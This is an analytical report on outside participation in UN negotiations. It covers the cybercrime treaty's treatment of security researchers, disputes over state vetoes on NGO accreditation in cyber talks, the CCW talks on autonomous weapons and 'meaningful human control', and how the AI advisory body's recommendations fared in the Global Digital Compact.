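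The committee approved the treaty in August 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it in December. The offence of illegal access, now Article 7, still depends on whether the access was "without right". States may, but need not, require dishonest intent when they write the offence into their own law. Elsewhere, as CyberScoop notes, the treaty encourages states to recognise the contributions of legitimate security researchers, subject to conditions. This gives governments a reason to protect researchers but does not oblige them to.

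In December 2024 HackerOne (2024), a company that pays hackers to find flaws in its clients' systems, criticised the treaty for failing to protect researchers and urged governments to protect them when implementing it. Campaigners now have to persuade parliaments and justice ministries country by country. The treaty takes effect once 40 states have ratified it.

### Did openness change the text?

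On this evidence, researchers gained little from the more open process beyond a favourable sentence. They may well have brought that sentence about, since they were the people asking for it, but they did not get the protection they wanted. States also adopted the treaty despite opposition from human rights groups and technology companies, according to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*.

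It is harder to say whether researchers would have done worse under a single-state veto. The OEWG never considered their request because it did not write criminal law, and the two talks also differed in many ways other than how they admitted participants.

| | Security talks (OEWG) | Cybercrime committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who could exclude an applicant | Any one state | The committee |
| When the first applicants got an answer | June 2022 | February 2022 |
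| How states adopted the text | Consensus | Vote possible |
| Result | Reports that bind nobody | A treaty that binds those who ratify it |
| Whose conduct it concerned | States | Individuals |

The cybercrime committee may have been more open than the OEWG partly because it chose its participants before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had damaged relations. It approved its list on the day the invasion began. Applications to the OEWG closed three months later, after Western technology companies had taken sides. Saalman recounts, for example, that in April 2022 Microsoft obtained a court order to take over seven internet domains used by a Russian hacking group. She thinks that governments' requests to companies for help contributed to Russian and Chinese objections to outsiders in the OEWG.

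The subject of the talks also affected access. The committee's chair stressed that the treaty prohibits conduct by individuals and does not regulate the behaviour of states. A researcher who wants a safer law on hacking threatens no particular government. In the OEWG, by contrast, a company that studies cyberattacks may have to say which government was behind them, and that government takes part in the talks.

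A third difference is that diplomats in the cybercrime talks could borrow wording from the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty, which already defined illegal access as access "without right". Guinchard calls the convention the de facto international treaty on cybercrime, and wanted to add her public interest defence to it. Researchers were therefore asking states to depart from familiar wording that many had already put into national law. They would have faced this difficulty under any admission rule.

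The comparison supports the modest conclusion that admission was not enough to get researchers the protection they asked for, even in a process that welcomed them and could take decisions over the objections of a few states. It is still unclear how much exclusion hurt technical groups in the OEWG.

### The argument over a state veto

The governments that spoke in July 2026 disagreed about what states' right to object is for and how freely states should use it. None denied that the right exists, which they had all agreed a year earlier.

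China said that it supports NGO participation in principle, but that outsiders have to respect the procedures states have agreed. According to the UN transcript, it argued in the afternoon meeting that the talks' conclusions matter for global rules only if every country can accept them. It said governments that want to hear from more NGOs can meet them in another room and take home whatever they find useful. This argument has some force, because rules on cyber conflict are of little use without the main cyber powers, and keeping them in the talks may be worth the loss of some expert advice.

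But accredited organisations do not negotiate. Under the rule, their role is "strictly consultative" and only states make decisions, which an hour of short speeches is unlikely to change. Their attendance can, however, add to what smaller delegations know. New Zealand said that, as a small and remote country, it does not always have ready access to outside experts, and that their presence levels the playing field. Kiribati said that the excluded organisations are often the partners that states like it depend on. For these governments, the veto gives an advantage to the states with the most experts of their own.

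Russia's main concern is that supposedly independent organisations work for its rivals. It told the OEWG in December 2022 that some of them "fulfill political orders". As an example, it cited a Harvard index of national cyber power, which it saw as an attempt to portray Russia as an organiser of cyberattacks (Russian Federation, 2022). In July 2026 it said that all the organisations it had blocked either made unfounded accusations about attacks or spread propaganda against states.

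The worry about rivals has some basis. Microsoft, for example, was not neutral in the war in Ukraine. Other governments share the worry. In 2026 the EU used its own veto against Positive Technologies, a Russian security company under EU sanctions, and Estonia explained that the company's clients include the FSB, Russia's security service. But the EU objected to one company and published its reasons, while Russia gave a single description for 43 organisations as different as a university law centre and an EU research institute. Poland said that the Łódź centre does none of what Russia described. Estonia added that criticising a state's conduct is not propaganda, and that states may rebut criticism but may not use accreditation to silence it.

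Russia's stated test could also make it harder for AI companies to get access. A company that publishes reports on how state-backed hackers misuse its models would be making the kind of accusation Russia objects to. A group that studies loss of control over AI, without accusing any government, might get access more easily.

The host country can also keep people out by not giving them visas. The United States said that it had objected to nobody in 2026, but it decides who gets a visa for New York. According to Pytlak, Russia complained in July 2022 that its expert had been unable to get one, and China said the same of some Chinese civil society groups.

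The majority vote that Canada and Chile proposed would stop a single government from excluding FIRST. It would probably help a Russian company less, because the company might struggle to win a majority. Russia therefore has little reason to give up the veto, and the rule cannot change without its agreement because decisions are made by consensus.

The dispute is now about the Mechanism's thematic groups, which are due to hold their first meetings, with briefings from technical experts, on 7–11 December 2026. Canada, the United Kingdom and several others say these meetings are informal, so blocked organisations can attend. The United Kingdom cited an OEWG meeting in May 2024 in which unaccredited organisations took part. China, Iran and Cuba want the plenary's admission rule to apply. The rule's wording supports Canada's position, because it requires accreditation only for plenary sessions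 and review conferences. But China warned that states will have less confidence in the groups' results if the groups follow looser rules, and the plenary can adopt those results only by consensus.

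## The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. NGOs and AI researchers have taken part in the talks from the beginning, and most of them wanted a treaty. In November 2026 states agreed to continue the talks until 2028 but did not promise a treaty.

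### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to limit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and the detailed rules are in five protocols, each on one kind of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers. States adopted the most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and has reported on the 2026 talks in its newsletter.

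The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Unlike the General Assembly, the CCW never takes a vote when consensus fails. Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office as saying that consensus has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement".

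Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has done most of the work. The name is misleading, because the group is open to every CCW member and most of the "experts" are diplomats, military officers and government lawyers. In 2023 states told it to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This let the group draft text that resembled a treaty without committing states to turning it into one.

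### What NGOs and scientists may do there

NGOs and research institutes attend as observers, and have had fairly easy access and usually some chance to speak. They register with the UN's disarmament office, without the state objections that kept so many organisations out of the cyber security talks. They can sit in on public meetings, circulate papers, hold side events, and speak when the chair calls on them, usually after states. Scientists attend with an NGO, a university or a government, or as speakers invited by the chair.

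Russia put this practice in doubt in November 2026. Two annual CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting an agenda. Russia would agree to one only if all observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day, "in a non-politicised manner", and the slot ended as soon as any state complained. Russia was targeting the EU, which attends as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine, but the condition would also have applied to NGOs. Ireland called the condition "a prospective veto" over what observers say, according to Løvold. A few days later Russia blocked the agenda of the CCW's review conference over the same issue, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports.

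The United States also objected to Russia's conditions, although it opposed a treaty as firmly as Russia did. A government risks little by letting NGOs speak if it is confident it can block what they ask for.

Observers are also absent from some of the most important meetings. In October 2026 the two ambassadors in charge of the review conference began closed consultations with diplomatic missions on the wording of a negotiating mandate, and states settled the final text in private in November.

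### How the subject reached the agenda

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of NGOs, launched publicly in April 2013. A month later Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, recommended that states pause development. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a first meeting on the subject in May 2014.

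Going from an NGO report to a UN mandate in a year is very fast, and outsiders probably deserve most of the credit. No UN disarmament body had autonomous weapons on its agenda before outsiders took up the subject. States might eventually have raised it themselves, since the Pentagon issued its own directive on autonomy in weapons within days of *Losing Humanity*, too soon to be a reply. But a military writing its own policy has no obvious reason to ask for an international debate about it.

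The campaigners also had a precedent in the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which came before any army had made them a standard part of its arsenal. Several NGOs in the coalition had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, so they knew the diplomats and the procedure.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a stronger position than the NGOs because the Geneva Conventions give it a formal role in the laws of war. In 2021 it proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed human supervision and limits on targets, duration, area and circumstances of use. ICRC (2026) later set out elements for a binding instrument, just before the expert group's last session.

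Most governments that want a treaty now favour this combination of bans and limits. The ICRC helped make it the standard proposal, but a diplomat drafting a new protocol might have arrived at the same structure without its help, because the CCW's full title includes the phrase "prohibitions or restrictions".

### The researchers' letters and technical advice

AI researchers made their best-known appeal in July 2015, in an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published during a conference in Buenos Aires. More than a thousand people had signed it by its release, including Stephen Hawking and many leading AI researchers. They warned of an arms race in weapons that would be cheap to mass-produce, and asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

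In August 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies wrote to the CCW. They welcomed the new expert group, offered it technical advice and asked states to find a way to protect people from autonomous weapons. They released the letter on the day the group should have met for the first time, but it did not meet until November because some states had not paid their dues.

The subject was already on the agenda before either letter appeared. States created the expert group in December 2016, 17 months after the first letter, but a more formal body was the normal next step after three years of informal meetings. The letters probably did more for the campaign's standing, because killer robots were harder to dismiss as science fiction once the people building AI systems had said they were worried. No passage of any CCW text clearly comes from the letters.

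Scientists also advised delegates directly. At the first meeting, in 2014, the chair had two roboticists debate. Ronald Arkin argued that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do, while Noel Sharkey doubted that machines could reliably tell civilians from combatants. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, addressed delegates in 2015. From 2017, the German government funded a group of scientists, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, to write reports for the talks.

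This advice helped delegates understand the technology, but governments could quote Arkin to oppose a ban or Sharkey to support one. More technical expertise therefore did not automatically help the campaign.

### The journey of "meaningful human control"

Article 36, a small British NGO and a founding member of the campaign, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on UK policy. The NGO argued that almost everyone considers a weapon with no human control unacceptable, but that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him is not really in control either, so the control has to be "meaningful".

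An officer who has to approve a hundred targets an hour picked by software has 36 seconds for each. The officer is formally in charge of every attack but can hardly check whether a vehicle is an ambulance. In 2016 the NGO Article 36 said real control would need predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, the chance to judge and intervene in time, and someone who is accountable.

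The term "meaningful human control" spread quickly. Governments were using it at the first CCW meeting in 2014, and the researchers put it in their 2015 letter. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons. The ICRC was still using the term in November 2026 in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), and the wider campaign for AI red lines has adopted it too. Part of its appeal was that people could use it in speeches without agreeing on what "meaningful" meant, but that vagueness is a problem in a treaty.

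The United States preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from the Pentagon's 2012 directive, to language about human control. The two can lead to different rules. A commander can exercise judgment once, when he decides to launch a weapon that will search for targets for hours. Control suggests that somebody can still supervise or stop the weapon afterwards.

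In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed 11 guiding principles, which say that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons but do not mention meaningful human control. In 2024 the Dutch chair of the expert group began presenting a "rolling text", a draft that he revised from session to session. This text came closer to the NGOs' idea. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control" but left out "meaningful".

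This is the best evidence that outsiders influenced the wording. A few people at an NGO proposed a phrase, governments began using it within about a year, and part of it was in the draft a decade later. Others shared the concern behind it, as the Pentagon's directive shows. But without the NGOs, the draft would probably have mentioned only judgement or responsibility, which commit a military to less.

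The gain did not last. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) reports that American and Russian negotiators removed safeguards on ethics and oversight from the draft at the group's final session in September 2026. It relays a Washington Post investigation based on three sources and internal documents. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) lists wording on human control among the losses.

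A blogger on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reports in *致命自主武器管控谈判破裂，美俄联手删除人类审查条款* (2026) that civil society observers had to leave on the last day. He says the negotiators then deleted requirements that weapons be predictable and reliable, that users consider ethics, and that a human review targets chosen by AI. His account is second-hand and should be treated with caution. If it is right, the negotiators removed much of what Article 36 had meant by control while no NGO was in the room to object.

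Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) was less gloomy. It said the final report did not show how much progress the group had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### Moving the question to New York

By 2023 the CCW had spent a decade discussing autonomous weapons, and its 2021 review conference had failed to agree on negotiations. Austria and its allies took the issue to the General Assembly, where one state cannot block a decision. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution each year since.

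| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The move brought in states that have not joined the CCW, about a third of UN members, including Egypt, Indonesia and Iran. They can watch the convention's meetings but have no say in its decisions. In the Assembly, their votes count the same as Russia's. According to Løvold, Egypt called in the First Committee in October 2026 for a fixed deadline for negotiations.

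The resolutions also gave outside groups a way to take part. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views from the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry as well as from states. The 2024 resolution set up two days of informal consultations in New York, open to all of these groups. Delegates from 96 countries attended on 12 and 13 May 2025. They could discuss human rights, ethics and the spread of the weapons to armed groups, whereas the CCW deals mainly with the laws of war.

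The consultations had no power to negotiate. Opponents of a treaty said that the subject belonged in the CCW, and even supporters kept sending it back there. Løvold reports that the resolution of October 2026 asked the CCW's members to start negotiating an instrument on these weapons. The Assembly could show how isolated the opponents were, but it left the decision to a body in which four of the five states that voted against the resolution have a veto. The fifth, North Korea, is not a member of the CCW.

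Support did grow inside the CCW over the same period. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring arm. The New York meetings may have contributed, but so may the approaching deadline. Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC had called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026, and the expert group's mandate was about to end.

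### What the November 2026 review conference decided

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed in October that the CCW hold 25 days of negotiations and produce a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days of talks in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, wanted the 2027 deadline. It said a mandate for anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

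Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed Schialer's version early in the conference week. He then describes how the text became weaker.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiations on a "draft protocol", to finish by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
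| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold relies partly on what delegates told him, but ABC News also reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". States should have rejected it by the test the campaign had set a few weeks earlier.

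The outcome is still slightly more than another round of discussion, because states now have a date and a task that could end in a protocol. But they have not agreed that a protocol would be binding, and Russia or the United States can refuse again in 2028.

### Why access did not produce a treaty

The simplest explanation is that states developing autonomous weapons don't want to give them up, and no amount of NGO participation changes that. ABC News describes Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop such weapons. Fear of rivals adds to the problem. After a summit on military AI in Spain, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" in which countries support responsible use in theory but worry that their adversaries will not follow the rules, according to btw.media.

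The American record fits this explanation. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against those of 2025 and 2026. A new administration in Washington can explain the change. The participation of NGOs and scientists can't, because they had much the same access throughout. Self-interest may also explain some of the support. Panama, for example, gives up very little by voting to restrict weapons it would not have built anyway.

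The opponents' interests only partly explain why there is no treaty on autonomous weapons. Supporters have kept negotiating in the CCW, which works by consensus, so the opponents can block an agreement. Russia and the United States also did not join the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines or the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, but other states negotiated those treaties outside the CCW after talks there had stalled or disappointed them.

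The supporters had a reason to stay, because a treaty without the main military powers would not directly bind the armies most likely to use these weapons. Campaigners answer that such a treaty can still create a stigma that affects states outside it, as they believe the landmine convention did. That argument has become harder to make since 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine convention because of the threat from Russia. Governments that felt threatened could also abandon a ban on autonomous weapons.

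More campaigning of the same kind is unlikely to settle the matter. Løvold reports that 94% of British respondents in a survey for the Future of Life Institute supported a treaty on AI weapons. In addition, 163 governments have voted for negotiations. A poll for an advocacy group may overstate public support, but the obstacle is clearly a few governments that are unmoved by such support.

Outsiders might have more effect on the supporters, who have to decide whether to go ahead without the opponents. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, has urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process outside the CCW, according to Løvold. States could then write their own rules on who takes part and decide by vote. But Russia and the United States would probably not join.

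## The AI advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

For civilian AI, the UN collected most of its advice before states negotiated, whereas in the weapons talks outsiders and governments argued over the same drafts for years. The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts, worked from October 2023 to September 2024. Thousands of organisations also sent the UN ideas for the Global Digital Compact, which states negotiated in 2024. The compact's final text and much of this advice are public, so anyone can compare them.

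### Choosing the 39 experts

The plan for an advisory body goes back to the Secretary-General's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. As the roadmap's co-champion for AI, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, recommended such a body together with Finland, France and several UN offices, according to the institute's *Global AI governance at the UN*.

The UN Secretariat asked for nominations to the advisory body in August 2023 and let people nominate themselves. It said in its call, *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, that it wanted a balance of regions, genders, ages and disciplines. The advisory body's slides, *Governing AI for Humanity*, list more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. The UN elsewhere mentions over 2,000 nominations, and both figures can be right if some people were nominated more than once.

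The UN had planned for up to 32 members, but on 26 October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres named 39, including his own technology envoy, Amandeep Gill. If the other 38 all came from the nominations, about one in 47 nominees was chosen. Guterres and his office made the selection without a vote by states, although states did later vote on the list for the Scientific Panel. The criteria were broad enough to justify many different lists.

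Sixteen of the 39 came from universities or research institutes, counting each person by the main post listed in the UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023). Nine came from governments, parliaments or courts, six from companies, and four from non-profits and foundations. The remaining four were Gill, an Israeli health-care executive, an Egyptian legal consultant and a French digital anthropologist. Excluding Gill, Europe and Asia had 12 members each, Africa six, Latin America and the Caribbean four, the United States three and Oceania one.

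The body was less regionally balanced than it appears, because the UN seems to have listed people by nationality. Four members worked for American technology companies: Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, James Manyika of Google, Mira Murati of OpenAI and Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face. They are listed under New Zealand, Zimbabwe, Albania and India, respectively. The other two company members came from Sony and Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. All members served in a personal capacity, but Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, and it is hard to see how she could have set that role aside.

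Safety researchers were much less represented. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, was the only member known mainly for his work on catastrophic risk. The list includes no staff member of an AI safety group and nobody from ICANN or a regional internet registry.

### What the experts heard

The members published an interim report in December 2023, less than two months after they first met, and then consulted on it. Their final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), gives the numbers:

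| Form of consultation | Scale |
|---|---|
| "Deep dives" on single issues | 18, with more than 500 experts |
| Written submissions | More than 250, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals |
| Survey on AI risks | About 350 experts |
| Survey on AI opportunities | About 120 experts |
| Briefings and consultations with states, UN bodies and others | More than 40 |

The members also met in person three times, in New York, Geneva and Singapore, and held over a hundred online discussions. The slides give a total of more than 2,000 experts and stakeholders.

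These figures show that many people had access and some could give their views, but not whose advice changed the report. The members called the report a "majority consensus" and did not expect anyone to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell who disagreed about what.

Extreme risk is an exception, because the members explained how they chose to treat it. They wrote that they had spoken with people who fear futures of division, unemployment "and even extinction", and cited the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk in a footnote. They did not know whether a good or a bad future was more likely, and said they would concentrate on near-term opportunities and risks. The report said the UN might need stronger powers, such as monitoring, verification and enforcement, if the risks became more acute. Safety groups had been heard, but the report did not recommend the remedy some of them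 wanted, an international AI agency with such powers. It discussed the idea in a section of reflections on the future.

### The seven recommendations

The members built their case for UN action on who was missing elsewhere. They looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the G7's and the declaration from the Bletchley summit on AI safety. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The final report recommends seven new arrangements:

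1. A **scientific panel** of independent experts would write an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests on its uses for development, and extra reports when new risks emerged.
2. A **policy dialogue** would bring governments and stakeholders together twice a year. States could also use it to share serious AI incidents voluntarily.
3. A **standards exchange** would keep a register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI systems, and look for gaps.
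4. A **capacity development network** would link UN-affiliated centres that offer officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs training, computing power and data.
5. A **global fund** would collect money and contributions in kind, for countries that cannot afford these things themselves.
6. A **data framework** would set out principles for AI training data, including standards on where the data comes from.
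7. A small **AI office** in the UN Secretariat would support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

None of these would have limited what a company may build or release. At most, a company would have faced better-informed governments and perhaps clearer standards.

### The Compact's year of consultation

The Compact had started earlier and separately, when Guterres proposed it in a 2021 plan for reforming the UN. During 2023 the UN invited written submissions and held eight thematic sessions, along with regional consultations in Africa, Latin America and Asia. That October, Gill told the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN conference on internet policy, that more than 7,000 entities had contributed (transcript in *Global Digital Compact And Beyond*, 2023).

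Other speakers on the same panel were less satisfied. Raúl Echeberría, from the private sector, said that small companies were largely unaware of the process, as were most people he had met at a recent summit of parliamentarians. Valeria Betancourt of the Association for Progressive Communications, a digital rights network, complained that civil society did not get information in time and did not know how the UN would use its input. Jordan Carter, speaking from the floor, asked governments to move "from consulting us to involving us".

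At another session of the forum, recorded in the Internet Governance Forum's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023), Gill described the process as having "an intergovernmental bias" with stakeholder input. He advised people who wanted more input to work with their own governments and join their national delegations.

By then Guterres had published his own proposals in a May 2023 policy brief. The Freedom Online Coalition Advisory Network's *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023), written by outside advisers to a group of governments that promotes internet freedom, criticised the mismatch between the brief and the consultation. The brief included some themes on which the UN had not asked for views, so it was unclear how the two fitted together.

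### How 93 principles became five

The best-documented AI submission came from 25 organisations that the Future of Life Institute brought together in March 2023. They included DeepMind, the OECD, the Carnegie Endowment, the Ada Lovelace Institute and several groups that work on severe risks, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The institute's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023) describes each step of the process.

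In the first round, participants answered a survey, anonymously if they wished. Two of its six questions followed the UN's form, which asked for principles and commitments. The participants proposed 93 principles and 63 commitments. The institute's staff then grouped similar ideas and put them on an online platform, where participants could comment and vote ideas up or down. They cast 253 votes on the principles, on average fewer than three per proposal, which is a weak basis for ranking them. Using the votes and comments, the staff condensed the principles to five. The process ended with a one-hour call with the participants.

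The first of the five principles is that developers should identify and reduce risks at every stage from an AI system's design to its use, and consider harm to society as well as to individuals. Transparency means that people can understand and inspect a system's outputs, and can opt out or challenge errors. Accountability means that every deployed system should have a party responsible for what it does. Fairness covers discrimination and the distribution of harms and benefits between groups. The fifth principle, shared prosperity, is that access to AI should be widespread.

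Condensing the ideas made them easier to support but removed most of what was distinctive. For example, one proposal behind the first principle concerned AI systems that seem safe individually but cause harm when they interact, and the final wording doesn't mention this risk. The commitments kept more detail. Participants wanted outside experts to inspect cutting-edge systems before release, without fear of prosecution. They also asked the UN to set up a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), to build a database of AI accidents, and to consider a ban on letting machines control nuclear launches.

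The institute also sent the UN its own feedback on risk, technological partnership, shared prosperity and "loyalty". The larger group's five principles do not include loyalty, so the institute does not seem to have used the exercise simply to get others to endorse its own list.

The survey also asked what participants knew about the Compact. Of 34 responses, 52.9% came from people who had not known about the process, although they worked for organisations that specialise in AI governance. The same share did not plan to make their own submission. In the final call, some explained that they had no staff to follow UN processes, did not know whether a submission would make any difference, and could not tell which of the many UN initiatives on AI deserved their time. These are sensible reasons for not taking part, but they meant that the UN missed out on the expertise it was asking for.

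### States take over the text

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations in 2024. They asked states for written input by 8 March and planned to circulate a first draft by the end of the month, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. They held some consultations with stakeholders. In August a coalition of internet organisations, the Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism (2024), said it still did not know how its contributions had affected the first draft or later ones.

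Markovski, who represents ICANN at the UN in New York, writes in *Key Takeaways from the U.N. Global Digital Compact Process* (2024) that useful feedback was lost because nobody recorded, transcribed or even took notes of it. He credits the two ambassadors with trying to involve outsiders, but says the General Assembly's rules of procedure hindered them.

The negotiators produced five revisions, and all of them met objections. On 12 July they put the third under a "silence procedure", under which a text stands unless a state objects before a deadline, here 3 p.m. on 16 July. At least one state objected, so the talks continued. Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) complained that the UN had published the earlier revisions but not this one. Yet ICANN's *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024) had quoted several paragraphs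 of it a day before the deadline. Stakeholders had the same formal rights, but those with good contacts in New York could read the draft while there was still time to influence it.

The advisory body had a better route than any of them. It published its final report on 19 September 2024, three days before states adopted the Compact, which was too late to change anything. But its members had circulated a draft summary in July, according to Lynch's *Who will control the internet?* (2024), written for the development news site Devex. An observer told Lynch that Gill had released it to key players "in an effort to influence the GDC negotiations". Gill belonged to the advisory body and was the Secretary-General's envoy for the Compact, so he could hand the experts' advice directly to the people writing the text. When Guterres set up the body, its task included feeding recommendations into the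 negotiations, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance* (2023).

### What states did with the recommendations

| Recommendation | Adopted Compact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | A commitment to establish it | Kept |
| Policy dialogue | A commitment to start it, with no mention of two meetings a year or of sharing incidents | Kept in outline |
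| Standards exchange | A call on standards bodies to work together | Weakened |
| Capacity development network | Support for capacity building, but no network | Dropped |
| Global fund | A request to the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options | Weakened |
| Data framework | Cooperation on data sets and a working group on data governance in general | Weakened |
| AI office | A request for a proposal for an office to coordinate digital work across the UN | Weakened |

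States kept the two ideas that cost little and bind nobody. They weakened or dropped those that needed money, new machinery or a larger role for the Secretary-General. The fund is the clearest example. Lynch reports that the advisory body first proposed $1 billion to start it, then cut this to $100 million. By July the negotiators had removed the fund from the draft, and the final text asks only for financing options that "take into account" the body's recommendation. At the summit where states adopted the Compact, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the company would set up its own $120 million fund for AI education and training, which was more than the advisory body's reduced proposal.

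The scientific panel also met opposition. In a confidential paper that Lynch quotes, the United States told other governments that proposals for new panels, funds or mechanisms were premature. A diplomat told him in July that states were still arguing over the wording on both the panel and the dialogue. Both stayed in the compact. The United States did not block the consensus in September, but it voted against the panel's members in 2026.

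Minkara, writing for the UN, calls the Scientific Panel "the direct product" of the advisory body's recommendation. The wording supports her, since the advisory body recommended an "independent international scientific panel on AI" of multidisciplinary experts and the Compact creates a multidisciplinary "Independent International Scientific Panel on AI". But the body's members were finishing their report while states were negotiating the Compact, and Gill was in touch with both groups, so some of the report's wording may have come from the negotiations.

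The idea of a panel like the IPCC predated the advisory body. France and Canada had announced plans for one in 2018, and the 25 organisations had asked for one in April 2023, six months before the advisory body existed. The advisory body's influence was probably in giving a familiar idea an official sponsor and a worked-out form just when states needed a text. The influence of the 25 organisations is much harder to establish, since they were one of several groups asking for the same thing and had nobody in Gill's position to take the request forward.

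### Looking for the five principles

Four of the five principles are easy to find in the adopted Compact. States promise to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight in AI systems. They endorse a responsible approach to a technology's whole life cycle, which is close to the submission's first principle, and they task the panel with assessing risks. The passages on capacity building and financing support the aim of shared prosperity. Fairness is more scattered, appearing in general commitments on human rights and gender equality and in support for data sets that represent more of the world's people.

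The Compact is vaguer than the submission about who has to do what. The 25 organisations wanted someone to be accountable for each AI system in use and people to be able to challenge its errors. In the Compact, states promise to promote accountability, a commitment loose enough that a government could claim to meet it by, for example, holding a conference.

Even a closer match would be weak evidence of influence, because these principles were common by 2023. In its survey form, the institute told participants that hundreds of sets of AI principles already existed and pointed them to a project that had compiled 158. One participant noted that fairness appeared in every framework in a Harvard study. The diplomats could have written the same passages without reading the submission, and some surely did.

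The participants' more unusual requests are a better test of the submission's influence. Of these, the Compact provides for the scientific body, but not for an accident database, outside inspection of advanced systems before release, or a ban on machine control of nuclear launches. Most of the omitted measures would have put duties on powerful companies or armed forces. On this evidence, the submission had no identifiable effect, though it may have helped make the idea of a panel look widely supported.

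### The internet bodies and the word "tripartite"

ICANN and its allies wanted a smaller change and were more successful. Costerton, the head of ICANN, and the heads of APNIC and ARIN had protested in 2023 when Gill's "tripartite" scheme counted them as part of civil society. They traced the word "tripartite" to the Secretary-General's policy brief, and from there to a single mention in the report of an earlier advisory board on multilateral reform.

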